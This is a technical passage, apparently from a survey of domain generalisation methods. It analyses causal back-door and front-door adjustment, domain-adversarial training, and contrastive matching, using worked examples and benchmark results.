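A better inference method would not solve the general problem, even if it used the labels as well as the inputs. Suppose a model has to recognise objects by shape and colour, and there are two environments of equal size. In one possible world, shape matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In another, the percentages for shape and colour are swapped.

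If shape and colour match the label independently within each environment, pooling the environments gives the same distribution in both worlds. Shape and colour both match the label in 64% of examples, only shape matches in 16%, only colour in 16%, and neither in 4%. Shape is the stable feature in one world and colour in the other, but no procedure can distinguish the two worlds from pooled examples alone, however many there are.

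Any method that infers environments therefore depends on an assumption from outside the data. Hossain and colleagues assume that differences in background mark different scanning conditions and that the background is a nuisance. That is plausible for luggage, but in other tasks the background carries stable information about the label, which the same method would treat as a nuisance. Tang and colleagues cluster on all features, which requires a weaker assumption about what is a nuisance but gives less reason to expect the clusters to be confounders.

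Additional records can replace such an assumption. The date of a photograph or the serial number of a camera may identify the environment well enough, even if nobody collected it for that purpose. But Wu and colleagues found that such records, such as the year of a paper, were not always informative enough to guide training.

### The case for a soft approximation

Some of these researchers make only modest causal claims. Liang and colleagues write that CURVE doesn't aim to identify true causal graphs or hidden confounders, and that its prototypes approximate environmental biases without being an explicit causal adjustment. They call the method a soft intervention. On this view, the back-door formula is a guide to designing the method, and experiments have to show whether it works.

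Tang and colleagues argue that a dictionary is a better regulariser than dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout removes useful and misleading features alike, whereas a dictionary module removes only what resembles a typical context, and its learned gate can protect features that the task needs. Even if the module doesn't change the optimum with unlimited data, it can still affect which solution a real network finds, because real networks train on limited data and stop well short of that optimum.

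CURVE provides some of the better evidence, because Liang and colleagues tested the model in a new environment with and without the dictionary step. They trained the model on simulated driving scenes with clear weather. On a different simulated dataset with varied weather and other roads, its accuracy was 68.1% with the step and 63.7% without it. On familiar data, the figures were 92.9% and 89.9%. The step therefore improved accuracy by 4.4 points in the new environment and 3.0 points on familiar data, and only the small difference between these gains is evidence of robustness in particular.

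Several of the other experiments also show that models with dictionaries or inferred environments usually improve on familiar data too. NuRD, the reweighting method from the previous section, did remove a useful association, and it lost accuracy on the original mixture in exchange for its gains under a reversed one. Improving on familiar data makes the dictionary and inferred-environment models attractive in practice, but it suggests that they work mainly as larger or better-regularised networks.

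Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the extra module but filling the dictionary with random vectors, or by assigning the pseudo-environments at random, and then testing on new environments again. If the gain remained, it would come from the extra capacity or the noise. If it disappeared, the contents of the dictionary or the clusters would matter, though they still might not represent a confounder. Tang and colleagues compared three clustering algorithms and got nearly identical results, but this doesn't answer the question because all three produce similar centres from the same features.

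## Removing domain information by adversarial training

Adversarial training pushes a network towards features that don't reveal the environment, so that the back-door sum makes no difference and a developer doesn't need to compute it.

### When the two predictions agree

Let m be a feature that a network computes from the input, and let P(y | do(m)) stand for the adjusted prediction, whether or not the causal graph justifies that name. Subtracting it from the ordinary conditional gives

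P(y | m) − P(y | do(m)) = Σ_e P(y | m, e) [P(e | m) − P(e)]

If m is independent of e, then P(e | m) = P(e), so every bracket is zero and the two predictions agree. Wang and colleagues call this agreement the "Backdoor Condition" and train their model until it holds. The predictions can also agree when m depends on e.

With two environments, the difference is a product:

[P(y | m, e=1) − P(y | m, e=0)] × [P(e=1 | m) − P(e=1)]

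For reviews that mention food in the airline and restaurant example, this product is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, the gap between 0.75 and 0.55. The product is also zero if the first factor is zero. Suppose m records whether a review contains words of praise, which appear in 10% of airline reviews and 90% of restaurant reviews. On both sites, 80% of the reviews with praise and 20% of those without it are positive. Both formulas then give 0.80 for reviews with praise and 0.20 for those without, but the site can still be guessed correctly from m 90% of the time.

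With three or more environments, the terms can also cancel by coincidence. If the positive rates at some value of m are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their weighted average is 0.5 both with equal weights and with weights of 5/12, 2/12 and 5/12.

### The domain classifier and the reversed gradient

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a network with three parts. An encoder turns the input x into a feature m, a label classifier predicts y from m, and a domain classifier predicts e from m.

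1. The encoder computes m for a batch of examples, and the two classifiers make their predictions.
2. The label classifier changes its weights to reduce its loss, L_y.
3. The domain classifier changes its weights to reduce its own loss, L_d.
4. The encoder changes its weights to reduce L_y − λL_d, which means making the label easier to predict and the environment harder.

The whole procedure looks for a solution of

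min over encoder and label classifier, max over domain classifier, of E[L_y − λL_d]

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier makes adversarial training easy to program. The layer leaves m unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass. Standard gradient descent software can then train all three parts at once.

Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, derive what the optimum means. For a fixed encoder, the best domain classifier outputs P(e | m). Its loss is then the conditional entropy H(e | m), the uncertainty about the environment that remains once m is known. The label classifier's lowest loss is H(y | m), so the encoder minimises

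H(y | m) − λH(e | m)

H(e | m) can't exceed H(e), and equals it only if m and e are independent. By itself, the adversarial term therefore pushes m and e toward the independence that makes the adjustment unnecessary. The full objective is a compromise, so it may leave some information about the environment in m or remove useful information about the label.

The praise feature shows how the second problem arises. With two sites of equal size, H(y | m) is 0.72 bits and H(e | m) is 0.47 bits, so the objective is 0.72 − 0.47λ. A constant feature contains no information about the label or the site, so its objective is 1 − λ. An encoder limited to these two features would output the constant for any λ above about 0.52, even though the praise feature has the same relation to the label on both sites.

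Ganin and colleagues justify the method by a bound from learning theory, not by the back-door formula. Apart from sampling error, the error in a new environment is at most the sum of three quantities: the error in the old environment, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two environments apart, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. They designed the method for domain adaptation, where unlabelled examples from the new environment can be used to reduce the second quantity. In domain generalisation there are no such examples, and making the training environments look alike doesn't guarantee that a new one will look like them.

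Even with unlabelled examples, adversarial training raised accuracy only slightly in their test on Amazon reviews. Over 12 pairs of product categories, the adversarial network averaged 76.3% accuracy, and the same network without the domain classifier averaged 76.1%.

### Comparing only examples with the same label

Full independence from the domain is the wrong goal for the shadow in the X-ray example. The disease affects the shadow in the same way at both hospitals, but the shadow is more common at the hospital where the disease is more common. A domain classifier can therefore use the shadow to guess the hospital, so adversarial training would penalise features that encode it.

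*Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2018) instead looks for a feature whose distribution among examples with the same label is the same in all environments. An adversarial version gives the domain classifier the label as well as m, or uses a separate domain classifier for each label. The lowest possible domain loss is then H(e | m, y), which reaches its maximum, H(e | y), when m is independent of e given y. The shadow meets this condition, so training does not push the encoder to remove it.

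The praise feature doesn't meet this condition, because 31% of positive reviews on the airline site contain praise, compared with 97% on the restaurant site. Both forms of adversarial training would penalise this feature, although P(y | m) is the same on both sites. As with other invariance constraints, the right choice depends on the causal graph.

The back-door formula does not justify the class-conditional version of adversarial training. For the shadow, the adjusted and ordinary predictions differ, even though the feature has the same distribution across domains within each label.

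The 2021 paper *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* aligns feature distributions across environments, both overall and within each label. For a binary label, both can match exactly only if the label is equally common in every environment or the feature doesn't help to predict it. This is because, when the distributions within each label match, a difference in label frequencies changes the overall distribution of any predictive feature.

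### The price of full independence

Differences in label frequencies also limit the accuracy of any classifier whose feature is independent of the environment. If the share of positive examples is p₀ in one environment and p₁ in another, the classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to at least |p₁ − p₀|.

1. The feature has the same distribution in both environments, so the classifier predicts "positive" equally often in both. Call this share q.
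2. In each environment, the share of positive predictions minus the share of positive examples equals the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives.
3. The error rate is the sum of those two rates, so it is at least as large as their difference. It is therefore at least |q − p₀| in one environment and |q − p₁| in the other.
4. By the triangle inequality, |q − p₀| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₁ − p₀| = d.

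If 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 50% at another, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40%. The average is therefore at least 20%, even if every X-ray shows the correct diagnosis beyond doubt.

In the praise example, 26% of airline reviews and 74% of restaurant reviews are positive, so d is 0.48. Labelling reviews with praise as positive and all others as negative gives an error of 0.20 on each site, or 0.40 in total. Any classifier that uses a feature fully independent of the site must do worse than this, because its total error is at least d.

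If the features are only partly independent of the domain, the lower bound on the total error is smaller. Let t be the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of feature values. The shares of positive predictions can then differ by up to t, so by the same argument the errors add up to at least d − t.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound of the same kind using the Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, another measure of how much two distributions differ. If the labels differ at least as much as the features,

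error₀ + error₁ ≥ ½ [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]²

For the two hospitals and a fully independent feature, this gives a bound of 0.07. The simpler bound of 0.40 is much stronger in this case, but both lead to the same conclusion.

Making features independent of the environment can fail even when label frequencies are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, inputs in the first environment lie between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half are positive. Inputs in the second lie between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half are positive. Labelling an input positive if it lies between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both environments perfectly. An encoder that adds 1 to the first group and subtracts 1 from the second makes their distributions identical, but each feature value then has opposite labels in the two environments. The error rates of any classifier using these features therefore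 add up to 1 across the two environments. Labelled data from both would reveal the problem, but in domain generalisation the second environment may be the unseen one.

Zhao and colleagues also used Ganin and colleagues' method to transfer between three collections of digits with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose rapidly in the first few training iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the training collection continued to rise. This fits the theory, although the collections also differ in many other ways.

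Akuzawa and colleagues ask how much invariance is possible without losing accuracy. They use the inequality

H(e | m) ≤ H(e | y) + H(y | m)

If m determines the label, the last term is zero, so the uncertainty about the environment given m can't exceed H(e | y). For the two hospitals, with equal numbers of X-rays, H(e) is 1 bit and H(e | y) is 0.85 bits. A feature that gives the right diagnosis every time must therefore contain at least 0.15 bits of information about the hospital.

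AFLAC trains the encoder so that the domain classifier's output matches P(e | y), the share of each environment among examples with the same label. When m determines y, this is the same as making m and e independent within each label. On one synthetic and three real datasets, AFLAC did better than methods that aim for full invariance. One motivating example is movement data from wearable devices, where each user is an environment. Some unathletic users avoided jogging, so a feature that recognises jogging necessarily carries information about the user.

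*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that combine full invariance with low training error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. It proposes matching features within each label, which avoids the bound because the classifier can then predict positive more often where positive examples are more common.

### Information that the domain classifier misses

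The derivation of the optimum assumes the best possible domain classifier. With a weak one, the features may appear to contain no information about the environment when plenty remains. Zhao and colleagues point out an extreme case, in which a classifier that can only give the same answer for every input cannot distinguish between any two distributions.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much information remains after adversarial training. They trained networks on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict a demographic attribute of the writer. This attribute plays the role of the environment. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the attribute from the encoder's output.

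In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted the writer's race with 49.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The new classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In the mention task, it reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training, the accuracies were 64.5% for sentiment and 71.5% for mentions, so the method removed some of the information but far from all of it.

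New classifiers also recovered the attributes from the data used for adversarial training, so memorisation doesn't explain the gap. A likely reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while a new classifier trains on the output of a fixed one.

Stronger adversaries helped only in part. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once cut the accuracy of predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn the main task. Larger adversaries helped with age and gender but not with race. When Elazar and Goldberg correlated race with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries increased the leakage of race.

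How much a leak matters depends on the purpose of removing the domain information. With two equally common environments, the best possible accuracy at guessing e from m is 0.5 plus the average distance of P(e=1 | m) from 0.5. An accuracy of 56% therefore puts this average distance at 0.06 or more. If the positive rates of the environments differ by 0.50 at every value of m, the adjusted and ordinary predictions differ by at least 0.03 on average. If the new classifier found nearly all the information about e that remains in m, this is a minor error for the back-door formula, but the leak is still a failure if the aim was to hide the writer's race.

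### Two encoders for recognising people

*Learning Domain Invariant Representations for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* combines adversarial training with an explicit back-door sum. Its system, DIR-ReID, takes a picture of a pedestrian and searches for the same person in pictures from other cameras. Each public pedestrian dataset counts as a domain.

One encoder computes an identity feature s, meant to capture things like clothing and body shape. The other computes a domain feature v for background, lighting and viewing angle. The paper treats v as a confounder that affects both s and the identity label y.

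DIR-ReID maximises the entropy of a domain classifier's output instead of reversing the gradient. The classifier learns to recognise the dataset, while the identity encoder learns to make it assign every dataset the same probability. According to the paper, this is a better goal than misclassification because a classifier that is reliably wrong still has information about the domain. A similar loss trains the domain encoder not to store the person's identity.

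The paper proves that s is independent of the domain at the optimum, assuming that all domains are equally common. But the five training datasets range from 7,264 to 36,411 images. If training draws images in proportion to these sizes, an accurate domain classifier can't give every dataset a probability of one fifth for every image, because its average output has to match each dataset's share of the training images.

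Adversarial training also has a more basic conflict with the identity labels. Each dataset has its own list of people, so the label determines the dataset and H(e | y) is zero. The inequality of Akuzawa and colleagues then becomes H(e | m) ≤ H(y | m), so a feature can hide the dataset only to the extent that it fails to identify the people in the training data. A compromise may still be useful, because at test time the system compares pictures of people it has never seen and doesn't need to identify anyone from the training data.

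The adjustment block joins the identity feature s_i of an image to the domain features v_k of K other images, and a classifier predicts the person from each combination. The paper writes the adjusted prediction as

(1/K) Σ_k P(y | s_i, v_k)

The loss, however, sums −log P(y_i | s_i, v_k) over all images and all K combinations. It therefore applies to each prediction before averaging, which avoids the problem of training an average. But y_i is the label of image i, while v_k comes from a different image. If the other images are chosen at random, v_k carries no information about the label, and the best prediction for every combination is the ordinary conditional P(y | s_i).

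The block is, in effect, data augmentation on features. It teaches the classifier that a person stays the same when the background changes. That is sensible, but it contradicts the paper's causal graph, in which v affects the label directly. If v has no such effect, P(y | s, v) equals P(y | s) and there is nothing to adjust for.

The table gives the rank-1 accuracy, which is how often the system's first choice was the right person, averaged over four unseen datasets. These models were trained on three other datasets.

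| Version | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity encoder only | 47.9% |
| Reversed gradients for both encoders | 49.0% |
| Entropy losses | 50.4% |
| Adjustment block without the entropy loss on identity features | 51.1% |
| Entropy losses and adjustment block | 53.4% |

In DIR-ReID, the adversarial part and the adjustment block both helped. The block had almost no effect unless the domain encoder also learned to recognise datasets, so the content of v mattered. At test time, DIR-ReID uses only the identity encoder and does no averaging, so any benefit must come from a better feature.

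After training on all five datasets, DIR-ReID had the highest rank-1 accuracy of the domain-generalisation methods the paper compared on three of the four test sets. Its largest lead was on PRID, with 69.7% against 62.9%. On i-LIDS it scored 79.0%, below the best competitor's 84.1%.

A second experiment used handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees for training and by 75 degrees for testing. The entropy losses raised accuracy from 46.4% to 58.2%, and the adjustment block raised it to 61.9%. Every rotation contained the same digits, so removing information about the rotation didn't require removing information about the label. This may be one reason the entropy losses added 11.8 points on digits but only 2.5 on pedestrians.

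### Reviews with an averaged prediction

Wang and colleagues classify product reviews without a domain adversary. They compute two features from the vector that BERT, a pretrained language model, gives for each review. The domain-specific feature has to predict the product category, and the sum of the two features has to predict the sentiment. Three further losses are meant to make the other feature, m, invariant:

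- the classification loss, which is the cross-entropy of a classifier that receives only m;
- the back-door loss, which is the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction described earlier, Σ_d P(d) f(m, d);
- the adjustment loss, which is the squared difference between the classification loss and the back-door loss.

The adjustment loss is meant to measure whether adjusting for the domain changes the prediction. However, the difference between the back-door loss and the classification loss can shrink to zero for any feature, including one that reveals the domain completely. As explained earlier, the back-door loss applies to the average, so the average converges to the ordinary conditional P(y | m), which is also the optimum of the classification loss.

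For reviews that mention food, both losses lead to a prediction of 0.75, so the adjustment loss is zero, although the correct adjusted prediction is 0.55. Fitting f(m, d) before averaging, as Landeiro and Culotta do, would give the correct value, and the two predictions would then differ by 0.20. It would also be better to compare predictions rather than average losses, since two classifiers can have the same average loss on a batch and disagree on individual reviews.

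Even a correct version of the loss would allow the praise feature, because its two predictions agree. This is an advantage over adversarial training for classification, but it means the loss doesn't enforce the independence that Wang and colleagues describe.

One test of the method used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with one category left out at a time. A harder test used airline, Amazon, film and Yelp reviews.

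| Method | Amazon categories | Four kinds of review |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 89.53% | 88.16% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 89.58% | 88.19% |
| Wang and colleagues, without the back-door and adjustment losses | 89.11% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, without the domain-specific part | 89.65% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, full method | 90.81% | 90.03% |

On the Amazon categories, the full method classified about 100 more of the 8,000 test reviews correctly than plain BERT. It also beat BERT on all 13 other product categories tested. The largest gain in the harder test was on airline reviews, where accuracy rose from 82.02% to 85.81%.

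The back-door and adjustment losses added 1.7 points on the Amazon categories. This gain is weak evidence for the causal explanation, because each loss can reach its minimum without an invariant feature. The extra classifier may simply have improved training.

Every domain in these tests had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, so d is zero and the bound implies no loss of accuracy from using independent features. Domain-adversarial training was still no better than plain BERT, which suggests that differences in label frequencies did not limit its performance here.

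### An adversary that tests predictions

An adversary can also check the other condition under which the two formulas agree, namely that the label has the same relation to the feature in every environment. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, propose a method of this kind. Their predictor g selects some of the measured variables and uses them to predict Y. For each environment, an adversary f_e looks for a pattern in the errors, using only the variables that g selected. The objective is

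min over g, max over all f_e, of Σ_e E_e[ℓ(Y, g)] + γ Σ_e E_e[(Y − g) f_e − ½ f_e²]

For given values of the selected variables, let r_e be the average error of g in environment e. The adversary's best choice is f_e = r_e, which makes the penalty ½ r_e². The penalty is zero only if g is correct on average in every environment, for all values of the selected variables.

The praise feature passes this test with predictions of 0.80 and 0.20, even though it reveals the site. The food feature fails because no single prediction can match both 0.30 and 0.80. The method isn't designed to hide the environment, so different label frequencies are not a problem in themselves.

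Gu and colleagues prove that their estimator finds the stable relationship if γ is large enough, there is enough data, and the environments differ enough. The last condition means that whenever adding variables to the stable ones would change the prediction, the prediction from the enlarged set must differ between at least two environments. According to Gu and colleagues, two environments can be enough, whereas invariant risk minimisation needs at least as many environments as variables, even for a linear model. The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the min-max problem, which gradient training may not find.

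The method also selects from already measured variables, so an image would first have to be converted into a set of meaningful features. It assumes that, for some selection of variables, the average label is the same function of those variables in every environment. The food example violates this assumption. Selecting the mention of food doesn't make the function the same on both sites, and neither does selecting no variables, because 12% of the airline reviews and 78% of the restaurant reviews are positive. The site affects the label directly in this example, as in the graph that justifies the back-door formula, and no selection that leaves out the site can be stable.

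## Contrastive learning across domains, and the front-door alternative

Adversarial training compares the features of whole environments, while contrastive learning compares the features of individual examples. It pulls the features of two images together if they show the same kind of thing, such as a cow in a pasture and a cow on a beach, and pushes them apart if they don't. The developer decides which examples to pair, and that decision plays the same role as the causal graph in the back-door formula.

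### The contrastive loss

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes standard contrastive learning, in which a positive pair is often two altered copies of the same image. Methods for domain generalisation usually pair examples of the same class from different environments and use examples of other classes as negatives. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) does this and also anchors the features to those of a pretrained model.

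Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, use this loss for an image j and its positive partner k:

loss(j, k) = −log [ exp(s_jk/τ) / (exp(s_jk/τ) + Σ_i exp(s_ji/τ)) ]

The sum runs over the images i in the batch whose label differs from that of j. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature τ is a positive constant. The fraction is the softmax probability of picking the partner from among the negatives.

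Suppose image j is a cow in a pasture, its partner is a cow on a beach, and τ is 0.5. A network that looks mainly at the landscape might start with the similarities in the second column:

| Compared with the cow in a pasture | Similarity at first | exp(s/τ) | Similarity later | exp(s/τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach (positive) | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.9 | 6.05 |
| Camel on grass (negative) | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
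| Camel in a desert (negative) | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

At first the fraction is 1.49/7.12 = 0.21 and the loss is 1.56. Later the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

The loss pushes each negative away in proportion to its term in the denominator, so at first it pushes the camel on grass about seven times as hard as the camel in the desert. Negatives that share the background of image j are the most useful for teaching a network to ignore backgrounds. Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, build on this by adjusting the temperature according to the probability that a negative comes from the same domain as image j, which gives more weight to negatives from similar domains. Their method outperformed other domain-generalisation methods on a variant of the MNIST digits.

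### What a perfect solution would give

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that all images of a class have the same feature φ(x) in every environment and different classes have different features. The feature then depends only on the label, so φ(x) ⊥ e given y. It also determines the label, so P(y | φ, e) is 0 or 1 and doesn't vary with e. The adjusted and ordinary conditionals therefore agree. Without conditioning on y, the feature may still depend on the environment, because label frequencies may differ between environments.

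The contrastive loss is not a back-door adjustment, because it neither estimates P(y | x, e) nor averages predictions over environments. The shares P(e) affect only how often each kind of pair appears in training, and changing them doesn't change the perfect solution. In the airline and restaurant example, if x records only whether a review mentions food, reviews with the same x have different labels, so no perfect solution exists, but the back-door formula still gives an answer.

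### Why the same class is not enough

Mahajan and colleagues argue that a feature can have the same distribution within each class in all training environments and still fail in a new one. In their example, x_c is the stable feature, and the label is positive when x_c is at least 0. Each environment adds its own constant α, and the model sees two measurements:

x₁ = x_c + α

x₂ = α

We can think of x_c as the density of a patch on an X-ray, and of α as the brightness that the scanner adds.

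| Environment | α | x_c, positive cases | x_c, negative cases | x₁, positive cases | x₁, negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the distributions are uniform. Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training environments, and a threshold of 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. In the test environment, the same threshold misses three quarters of the positive cases, and accuracy falls to 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers x_c and classifies every example correctly, but its distribution within each class varies between environments, so class-conditional alignment would penalise it.

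The example depends on the distribution of x_c within a class differing across environments. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if this distribution stays the same, class-conditional alignment is safe, meaning that the feature carries no information about the environment beyond what x_c carries.

In practice, alignment can fail even then. Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on a "slab" dataset with two features. One has a simple linear relation to the label that becomes noisier from one environment to the next, while the other has a more complicated relation that stays the same. ERM reached 57.6% accuracy in the test environment, and six methods that align distributions, within classes or overall, reached between 53.0% and 64.7%. They suggest that networks learn the simpler feature first and then satisfy the alignment penalty by shifting that feature's distribution. When they paired examples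 with the same value of the stable feature, accuracy rose to 77.8%, though this requires knowing the stable feature in advance.

### Matching objects instead of classes

They therefore propose to pair inputs that show the same object and so share the same causal features, such as photographs of one person from several angles. In their causal graph, the object determines the causal features x_c, which cause the label. The environment changes other features of the image and may be correlated with the object. x_c is independent of the environment given the object, but not necessarily given only the class. As in Zhang and colleagues' graph, the back-door sum would change nothing for x_c itself.

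If we know which images show the same object, training minimises the classification loss plus λ times the distance between the features of these matched images. In the scanner example, an object with x_c = 1.5 gives x₁ = 2.5 in one environment and 3.5 in the other, so the penalty discourages using x₁ as a feature but allows x₁ − x₂.

But the penalty doesn't rule out every bad feature. One that it allows is 1 if x₁ is at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise. Matched examples always have the same value for this feature, and it classifies all the training data correctly, so both parts of the loss can be as low as they are for the right feature. It still fails in the test environment. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the true function minimises the loss, but not that it is the only function that does. They also prove that x_c can't be identified from such data, even when the objects are known.

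MatchDG is their method for data without recorded objects. It has two phases.

1. Pair each image at random with images of the same class from other environments.
2. Train a network with the contrastive loss alone.
3. Every few epochs, replace each image's partners with the closest same-class images from other environments, as measured by the current features. Repeat until training converges.
4. Compute a final set of matches, then train a classifier with the classification loss and the matching penalty.

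The first phase leaves out the classification loss so that it can't interfere with the matches. The method assumes that two inputs of the same class have more similar causal features than two inputs of different classes, but this doesn't determine which inputs within a class should be matched. Step 3 works only if closeness in the network's features reflects the object rather than, for example, a similar background.

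Matches can be checked on rotated images, because the same originals appear at every angle. On handwritten digits, 28.9% of MatchDG's matches were correct, compared with 15.8% for matches based on ERM features. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 17.9% and 2.1%. The table gives accuracy on unseen environments. "True pairs" shows the accuracy the method could reach if given the true matches, and the hybrid version adds pairs made by altering an image.

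| Test | ERM | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | Hybrid | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five training angles | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | – | 96.0% |
| Digits, two training angles | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | – | 80.4% |
| Clothing, two training angles | 26.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% | – | 41.8% |
| PACS, smaller network | 81.7% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 84.4% | – |
| Chest X-rays, RSNA | 55.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 64.3% | – |
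| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 60.9% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 60.6% | – |
| Chest X-rays, NIH | 53.4% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 57.6% | – |

On the rotated images, better matches clearly led to better accuracy. The gap between random and true pairs was widest with few training angles, when the training data contain the least evidence about what rotation does. On PACS, random pairs were hardly better than ERM, and another method, RSC, scored 85.2%, beating the hybrid. On CheXpert, all three matching methods fell below ERM, while invariant risk minimisation reached 63.3%.

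### What the pairs assume

In the X-ray experiment, every positive pair shares a nuisance, the position of the image. Mahajan and colleagues moved all healthy images downwards in the training data but not in the test data, so healthy training images from different hospitals share a position that differs from that of the pneumonia images. A network that encodes only position would solve the contrastive task perfectly and then diagnose pneumonia in every test image. No choice among the recorded same-class pairs can prevent this. Altered copies can help if the alterations move the image, which may be why the hybrid version did better than MatchDG on all three X-ray tests.

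The opposite error is to pair examples that differ in a causal feature. If many pairs match a cow with visible horns to one with hidden horns, the loss discourages the network from encoding horns. This doesn't hurt performance in training as long as other clues suffice, but horns might be the best clue in a new environment where tall grass hides the rest of the animal.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) measured which image properties the learned features retain under different ways of making pairs. The images show an object under a spotlight against a coloured background, and a score of 1 means that the features predict a property perfectly. When the pairs differed only by large crops, the score was 1.00 for the background's hue but only 0.43 for the object's class. Crops of one image nearly always share its background colour,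 so the network could match them by colour alone. When the pairs also differed by colour distortion, the score for class rose to 1.00 and the score for the object's own hue fell from 0.88 to 0.29, which is the right outcome only if colour is a nuisance variable.

Like a causal graph, pairs therefore encode what can change without changing the label. Some developers can specify pairs more easily than a graph. A hospital, for example, may be unable to draw a graph of everything that affects its X-rays but able to image some patients on two scanners.

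### Aligning the effects of features

Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *Contrastive-ACE*, compare what features do to the classifier's output instead of comparing the features themselves. They measure this by the average causal effect (ACE). For a classifier g and feature number k with the value α, it is

ACE_k(α) = E[g(z) | do(z_k = α)] − average over z′ of E[g(z) | do(z_k = z′)]

To estimate it, they take the following steps.

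1. Give each feature an interval of length 1 around its mean.
2. Fix z_k at α, draw all other features uniformly from their intervals, and average the classifier's outputs.
3. Subtract the average output when all features, including z_k, are drawn uniformly.
4. Repeat this for every feature and join the results into one vector c for the image.

The loss compares the vector c of an image with that of a random image of the same class and a random image of another class:

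max{dist(c, c_same) − dist(c, c_other) + δ, 0}

The loss is zero once the same-class vector is closer than the other by at least the margin δ, which is 0.05. This version doesn't use environment labels. A second version adds an adversary trained to predict the environment from c.

For a linear classifier with weights w_k, the effect is simply

ACE_k(α) = w_k × (α − mean of z_k)

In an example from the paper, two images have the features (0.5, 1) and (0.7, 9), and the weights for one output are 0.5 and 0.1. The features differ by 0.2 and 8, but their effects on the output differ by only 0.1 and 0.8. The loss therefore gives little weight to differences in a feature that the classifier barely uses, even if that feature varies widely between environments. This is a sensible improvement on aligning the features directly, because a feature that records the style of an image does not affect the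 output while its weight is zero.

The causal interpretation is weaker. All domains share one classifier, so the mechanism from features to output is already the same and only the feature values differ, although Wang, Liu and colleagues describe the method as aligning causal mechanisms across domains. The ACE also measures an effect on the model's output, not on the true label. It averages over the other features as if they were independent and uniformly distributed, whereas a back-door adjustment would weight their values by how often they occur in the data.

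They also ran a control that applies the same contrastive loss to the features:

| Benchmark | ERM | Loss on features | Loss on effects | Loss on effects, with domain adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.6% | 79.2% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| PACS | 86.7% | 85.2% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Office-Home | 66.4% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
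| miniDomainNet (four image styles) | 65.2% | 67.0% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

Applying the loss to effects worked better than applying it to features on all five benchmarks, and on PACS applying it to features did worse than ERM. However, each figure averages only two runs, and the models were chosen using validation data from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have for a new environment.

The details of the causal estimate had little effect on accuracy. When Wang, Liu and colleagues made the sampling intervals up to 50 times as wide, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points on the three benchmarks they tried. The width would make no difference for a linear classifier, so this small change fits the view that the loss mainly reweights features by how much the classifier uses them.

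### Front-door adjustment

None of these contrastive methods removes a confounder that nobody recorded. Miao, Yuan and Kuang (2022), in *Domain Generalization via Contrastive Causal Learning*, try to do so by combining contrastive learning with another of Pearl's formulas, front-door adjustment. It doesn't require the confounder to be observed. It requires a mediator m, a variable through which x affects y, that meets three conditions:

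- every causal path from x to y passes through m;
- no unblocked back-door path leads from x to m;
- x blocks every back-door path from m to y.

The formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

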